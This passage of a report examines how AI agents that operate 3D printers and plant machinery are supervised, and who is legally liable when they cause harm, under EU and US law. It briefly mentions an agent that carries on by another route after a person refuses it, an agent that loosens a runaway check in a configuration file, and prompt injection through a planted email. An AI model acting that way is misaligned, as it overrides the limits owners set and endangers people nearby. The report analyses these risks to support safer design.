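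A refusal may not stop the agent either. One interviewee in that study refused several requests, but the agent continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set. If an owner refuses to let an agent print a part, the agent might try a second printer or order the part from a print service. To be effective, a refusal has to cover the unwanted result as well as the particular command.

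Many people avoid the burden of refusing by turning off approval requests. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had let the agent act without asking. A printer owner does the same by setting `PRINT_REQUIRE_CONFIRMATION=0` after repeated interruptions.

### The guidance of December 2025

The guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 is the most prominent official advice on AI in industrial plants. Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it. It covers critical infrastructure such as power stations and waterworks, but not home printers.

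The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they may be unreliable and can make up information. They also advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Any process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and a failing AI system shouldn't disrupt critical operations. The NSA (2025), one of the nine agencies, summarises the advice on human involvement more narrowly, mentioning a human in the loop only for critical decisions.

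They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice, so human supervision may come too late. Where AI is changing a plant's control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to determine when to bring in a person. An operator would then be alerted when a pressure approaches its limit but wouldn't have to approve every small change of setpoint. This requires far less of the operator's attention, but it works only if the threshold leaves enough time to act.

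The agencies also recognise that people can become less able to take over from an AI system. False alarms from the system add to operators' mental load, and people who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. A plant that plans to fall back on manual control therefore has to let its staff practise it. The guidance recommends teaching staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, including their own senses.

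A plant could follow the guidance's advice about human involvement and still break its advice about safety decisions. If a language model recommends raising a trip point and the operator accepts every recommendation, the model is making the safety decision in practice. The guidance creates no legal requirements and describes all actions taken under it as voluntary, so no agency can enforce it.

### When fixed limits protect better

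For fast or frequent decisions, the evidence favours limits that work without a person. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. Requiring both the check and human approval would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%, but people would have had to answer questions throughout every session.

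Anthropic's check is itself an AI model, so it can make mistakes that a simple limit can't. A rule that refuses any nozzle temperature above 260 °C works the same way no matter how many requests it has checked or what explanation the agent gives. It also takes milliseconds instead of 45 seconds.

Limits protect people only if someone is willing to set them. Yan let one group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each type of action. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when asked, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is less certain than a fully randomised one. Still, the results suggest that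 manufacturers should set firm limits on the most dangerous commands by default, because owners will often put off the decision.

Approval may also shift blame more than it reduces risk. If an approver late in a shift catches 5% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, the approver is on record as having approved the other 95%. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes a related argument about decisions such as medical treatment and hiring, where a person can remain formally responsible while the system shapes their attention and confidence. None of the experiments measured how companies assign blame, but a company has an incentive to keep an approval step that protects it in a dispute, even if the step rarely stops a dangerous command.

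Human approval is still worth keeping. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of single permission requests, which suggests that they think more carefully about plans. Many of those rejections may be about taste rather than danger, but someone who reads a plan closely enough to dislike it is more likely to notice a hazard. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

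Designers can also reduce how often a system asks for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that combine related actions into one request, or let an agent work inside a restricted area and ask only before leaving it. On a printer, the restricted area could be a narrow range around the owner's approved temperature.

Asking a person for approval is most useful when they can check something the software can't, such as whether the build plate is clear or which spool is loaded. If fixed limits handled 36 of the 40 requests an hour, the approver could spend five minutes on each of the other four, which is enough time to walk over to the machine and look. Approvals would then take 20 minutes an hour instead of 30.

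## Legal duties and responsibility for harm

Suppose an owner in the European Union connects a third-party AI agent to a desktop 3D printer, and the agent starts a print while the owner is asleep. The temperature sensor works loose, and the heater stays on and starts a fire that damages a neighbour's flat. The neighbour might blame the printer's maker, the author of the software that connects the agent to the printer, the AI provider or the owner.

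Product safety law sets out what a manufacturer must do before selling a printer. Liability law determines who pays if the printer damages someone's flat. A breach of safety law makes a liability claim much easier to win.

### What the printer's maker has to build

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It excludes ordinary office machinery, except for 3D printers. It also excludes most household appliances for domestic use, so a plug-in heater falls under other product laws. A maker of hobby printers might try to use that exclusion, although it is doubtful that a machine that manufactures parts counts as a household appliance.

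Several of the requirements match problems that agents can cause or worsen:

| What the manufacturer must ensure | A problem it bears on |
|---|---|
| Connecting another device, even remotely, does not create a hazardous situation | An owner connects an agent |
| The machine does not start unexpectedly, including when a lost network connection returns | Bambu Lab's stuck messages in 2023 |
| The control system withstands reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts | An outsider gets a command through to the heater |
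| Neither the machine nor its operators can change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard | An agent loosens the runaway check in a configuration file |
| The machine avoids any risk of fire or overheating | A temperature sensor comes loose |

The regulation doesn't forbid an AI agent from starting a print when nobody is present. Starting a machine normally requires a deliberate action on a control made for that purpose, but a machine in automatic mode may start without anyone's intervention if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must therefore make unattended starts safe without relying on someone being there.

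These duties cover the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It is much harder now than a few years ago for a maker to argue plausibly that it hadn't foreseen language models operating its printers, because Prusa itself offers such a connection and hobbyists publish servers that provide one for most major brands.

The European Union sets stricter rules when machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting people by camera. If such a component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", an outside body must assess it, whereas the maker of an ordinary printer can assess its own product. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and allow people to correct it at all times.

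The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025) reads it as covering most machine-learning components, even those that stop learning before sale. Intertek is a testing company and would gain business from that reading, but a model that no longer learns is just as hard to inspect as one that does. Even if Intertek is right, an agent that only chooses print jobs performs no safety function, so it needs no outside assessment.

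### The start date and the AI Act

Machine builders' industry groups asked to postpone the rules on connected devices and control systems to 11 December 2027. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) describes the industry's concern that companies may interpret some requirements differently, because these have to align with other new laws. The groups estimated that compliance would cost more than €1 million for each platform design, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that the dangers of remote access to machines were already well known.

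A July 2026 amendment didn't include the delay, and a later Northern Ireland Assembly paper still gives 20 January 2027 as the start date.

The European Union made that amendment through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as AI safety components in water or electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design.

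The Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that this makes the regulation the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

Those requirements probably won't cover the agent in the overnight fire. High-risk status depends on the product needing an outside assessment, and an ordinary desktop printer doesn't need one. Under the Omnibus, AI used only for convenience, automation or better performance is also not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A bad command may only waste plastic on a printer with a working thermal fuse, but could start a fire on one without it. Whether an agent counts as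 a safety component could therefore depend on whether the printer has a working thermal fuse, which costs very little.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds security duties for connected hardware and software, including printers and any connecting software that a company sells. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. A printer server sold with the default PIN 123456 would probably not meet the requirement for secure default settings. The act addresses security weaknesses, and the overnight fire may not involve one, since the owner gave the agent its access.

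### Who pays for the neighbour's flat

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Parliament notes that the directive covers only products placed on the market after that date. A 1985 directive still governs older products, including nearly every printer people own today.

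Under the new directive, software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Digital manufacturing files, which contain the information a machine needs to make an object, are also products. If a company sold the owner a G-code file that overheated the nozzle, the file could be the defective product.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. A warning such as "never leave this printer unattended" doesn't make an otherwise defective printer safe.

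#### The printer's maker

If the printer's runaway protection was missing or didn't work, the neighbour has a good claim against its maker. The heater would have overheated in the same way if the owner had started the printer by hand. The maker can't reduce what it owes the neighbour because the owner or a hacker also contributed to the harm.

The law is less clear on when the maker is also responsible for a fault in the agent. The directive makes manufacturers responsible for connected components that they supply, authorise or consent to. According to its recitals, which guide courts but are not binding, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by recommending certain brands. Bambu Lab's developer mode appears only to make a connection possible. Prusa supplies its own connection, so it would be responsible for a defect in that software. A neighbour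 could argue that Prusa had also authorised the AI services the software connects to, but no court has yet decided such a case under the new directive.

#### The software author and the AI provider

A developer who supplied the connecting software commercially could be liable if, for example, the software sent a start command twice or ignored its own temperature ceiling. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

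To succeed against the AI provider, the neighbour has to show that the AI system was defective and that the defect caused the fire. That is difficult if the agent started a reasonable print with the owner's permission. The neighbour has a stronger case if the agent invented a temperature or obeyed an instruction planted in an email, which is known as prompt injection. Manufacturers can escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but researchers have written about prompt injection for years. The provider's terms of service can't limit the neighbour's claim.

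The directive also excludes information from its definition of a product. If the agent had only told the owner to print at 290 °C, the provider might argue that the advice was information. That argument is much weaker when the agent sets the temperature itself.

#### The owner

The directive covers manufacturers and sellers, not ordinary users, so any claim against the owner depends on national law. In France, for example, someone who holds the property where a fire started is liable to third parties only if the fire was their fault or that of someone they are legally responsible for. Switching off the confirmation prompt or ignoring a recall might count as fault, but following the maker's instructions for unattended printing probably wouldn't. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

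If the owner's own furniture burned, the owner could claim against the manufacturers too, but a court could reduce the compensation if the owner had been negligent, for example by failing to install a safety update. The directive doesn't provide compensation for the defective printer itself.

#### Proving the claim

The neighbour has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, which is hard if the printer melted in the fire. Under the new directive, a court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose required evidence or if the product doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the neighbour need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the fire, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

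When several companies are liable for the same damage, the neighbour can recover the full amount from any of them. An insurer that has paid for the repairs can often bring the claim in the neighbour's place, and is more likely than the neighbour to be able to afford a fire investigator.

### Workplace rules and liability in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the Machinery Regulation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers rather than machine makers, so its rules wouldn't apply to a hobbyist's overnight print. Its machine-guarding rule (29 CFR 1910.212) requires employers to protect workers from hazards such as rotating parts and flying chips. This duty is the same whether a person or an AI agent starts the machine.

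The lockout rule (29 CFR 1910.147) applies when workers service or maintain a machine that could start unexpectedly. They must isolate the machine from its energy source with a device that physically blocks the energy, such as a disconnect switch, and lock or tag that device. Push buttons and other control-circuit devices don't count. Pausing an AI agent or revoking its access doesn't count either, because another command could still start the machine. Unplugging is enough for a small printer that runs only on mains power, provided the worker keeps control of the plug.

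The rule doesn't cover most normal production work, although it applies if workers have to bypass a guard or reach into the danger area. The word "unexpectedly" also limits it. In 1996 a federal appeals court held that the rule didn't cover certain General Motors machines because they gave workers clear warning before starting. OSHA proposed removing the word "unexpected" from the rule in 2016 but dropped the proposal in 2019. An employer might therefore argue that an agent's restart isn't unexpected if a buzzer sounds long enough for everyone to get clear.

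Product liability is mainly state law. Most states recognise claims for manufacturing defects, unsafe designs and inadequate warnings, and a neighbour who never bought the printer can usually sue. In many states, someone who claims that a design was unsafe must show that a reasonable alternative existed, and a design with a thermal fuse would be an obvious candidate. The maker could argue that the owner changed the product by connecting an AI agent, but the success of that defence would often depend on whether the maker should have foreseen the change.

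Software is less certain to count as a product, because American courts have traditionally applied product liability rules to physical goods. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed, but the parties settled before a final judgment. Where product liability doesn't apply, the neighbour can still sue for negligence, but must prove that the software's author, the AI provider or the owner failed to take reasonable care.

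### Bills to block firearm files

Some American proposals would regulate what a printer makes rather than how safely it runs. In early 2026, New York's governor and legislators in Washington State and California proposed requiring 3D printers to detect and refuse designs for firearms or their parts. Under California's AB 2047, the state's Department of Justice would set standards for the detection software. These descriptions cover the proposals as introduced, not any enacted version.

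Supporters of checking files at the printer point out that a printed gun has no serial number and that its maker can avoid a background check. Printers can also produce small parts that convert a pistol to automatic fire. File checks would stop some people before they make a weapon, whereas a ban on possession can be enforced only after police find the weapon. Supporters can also cite colour photocopiers, many of which will not copy banknotes.

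Banknotes carry a standard pattern that copiers can look for, but gun parts don't. Many of them look like ordinary tubes, brackets or springs, and the G-code that reaches a printer contains movements and temperatures, not a description of the object. Even a fairly accurate detector would mostly stop innocent prints. Suppose one print in 10,000 is a gun part, and the detector catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. In a million prints, it would stop 99 gun parts and 9,999 harmless objects. (These rates are invented, but gun parts are certainly a very small share of what people print.)

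A determined person could also leave the detector out, because owners can install open-source firmware on many printers or build a printer from parts. A manufacturer could lock the firmware, but that would also stop owners from installing their own safety fixes. Running the check in the cloud reduces privacy, because the printer has to send every design to a company, including unreleased products and medical models. A check on the printer itself avoids this but needs more computing power and regular updates.

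None of these proposals would have prevented the overnight fire, because a detector that correctly recognised the part as a bracket would have let the print begin. They do show that legislators are willing to require a built-in safety check in consumer printers. A limit on unattended heating would be far easier to define and test than a ban on certain shapes.

### Where responsibility runs out

#### Machines that were lawful when sold

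A printer sold in 2025 under the old rules stays lawful after January 2027, and the Machinery Regulation doesn't require its maker to redesign it for AI agents. The European Union treats someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine as its new manufacturer, except for home users who modify their own machines.

Even a commercial print farm that connects an AI agent to its printers might not count as substantially modifying them. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer didn't foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes further protection necessary. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Connecting an agent may require neither, so a print farm could connect an agent to 200 old printers without anyone having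 to repeat the manufacturer's risk assessment. The farm must still protect its own workers, but that duty doesn't cover people living in the flat upstairs. It would be reasonable to require a new assessment whenever a business lets software start a machine that previously needed a person to start it.

#### Software without a seller

Suppose the only cause of the fire was a fault in a free printer server that a volunteer wrote. The product liability directive doesn't apply to the volunteer, and neither does most of the Cyber Resilience Act. The neighbour could still sue for negligence under national law, but the volunteer may have no insurance and live on another continent.

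The exemption is reasonable because few people would publish free software if one bug could cost them a house. But a company that builds the volunteer's code into a printer it sells is liable for defects in that code. Software supplied for a price, or in many cases for personal data, isn't exempt either. Kiln is open source but has a paid feature, so its developers probably can't rely on the exemption for everything they supply. The neighbour's best remaining claim is often against the printer's maker, on the grounds that a safe printer should withstand a bad command from any software.

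#### Missing records of who gave the command

To decide who is liable for a fire, a court needs to know who or what started the print. The printer's log may show only that a command arrived at 2 a.m. from the owner's account, which the agent also uses. The software connecting the agent to the printer might have a better record, but it often runs on a small computer beside the printer, which may have burned in the same fire.

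The Machinery Regulation mainly requires logs of software changes and of decisions by software-based safety systems, not of ordinary print commands. Manufacturers keep the safety logs only to show an authority that the machine complies, so it is unclear whether a neighbour could obtain them. The Cyber Resilience Act will require products to record relevant internal activity, including access to functions, but users can opt out. According to the recitals of the liability directive, a court should presume a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires, but this presumption doesn't help where no law requires a record of who issued a command.

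The agent should have its own account, as in an industrial plant. The log should record each command's time, source and any approval, and should be stored outside the room with the printer. It could protect the owner as well as a neighbour, because without it the owner may be unable to show that the agent started the print.
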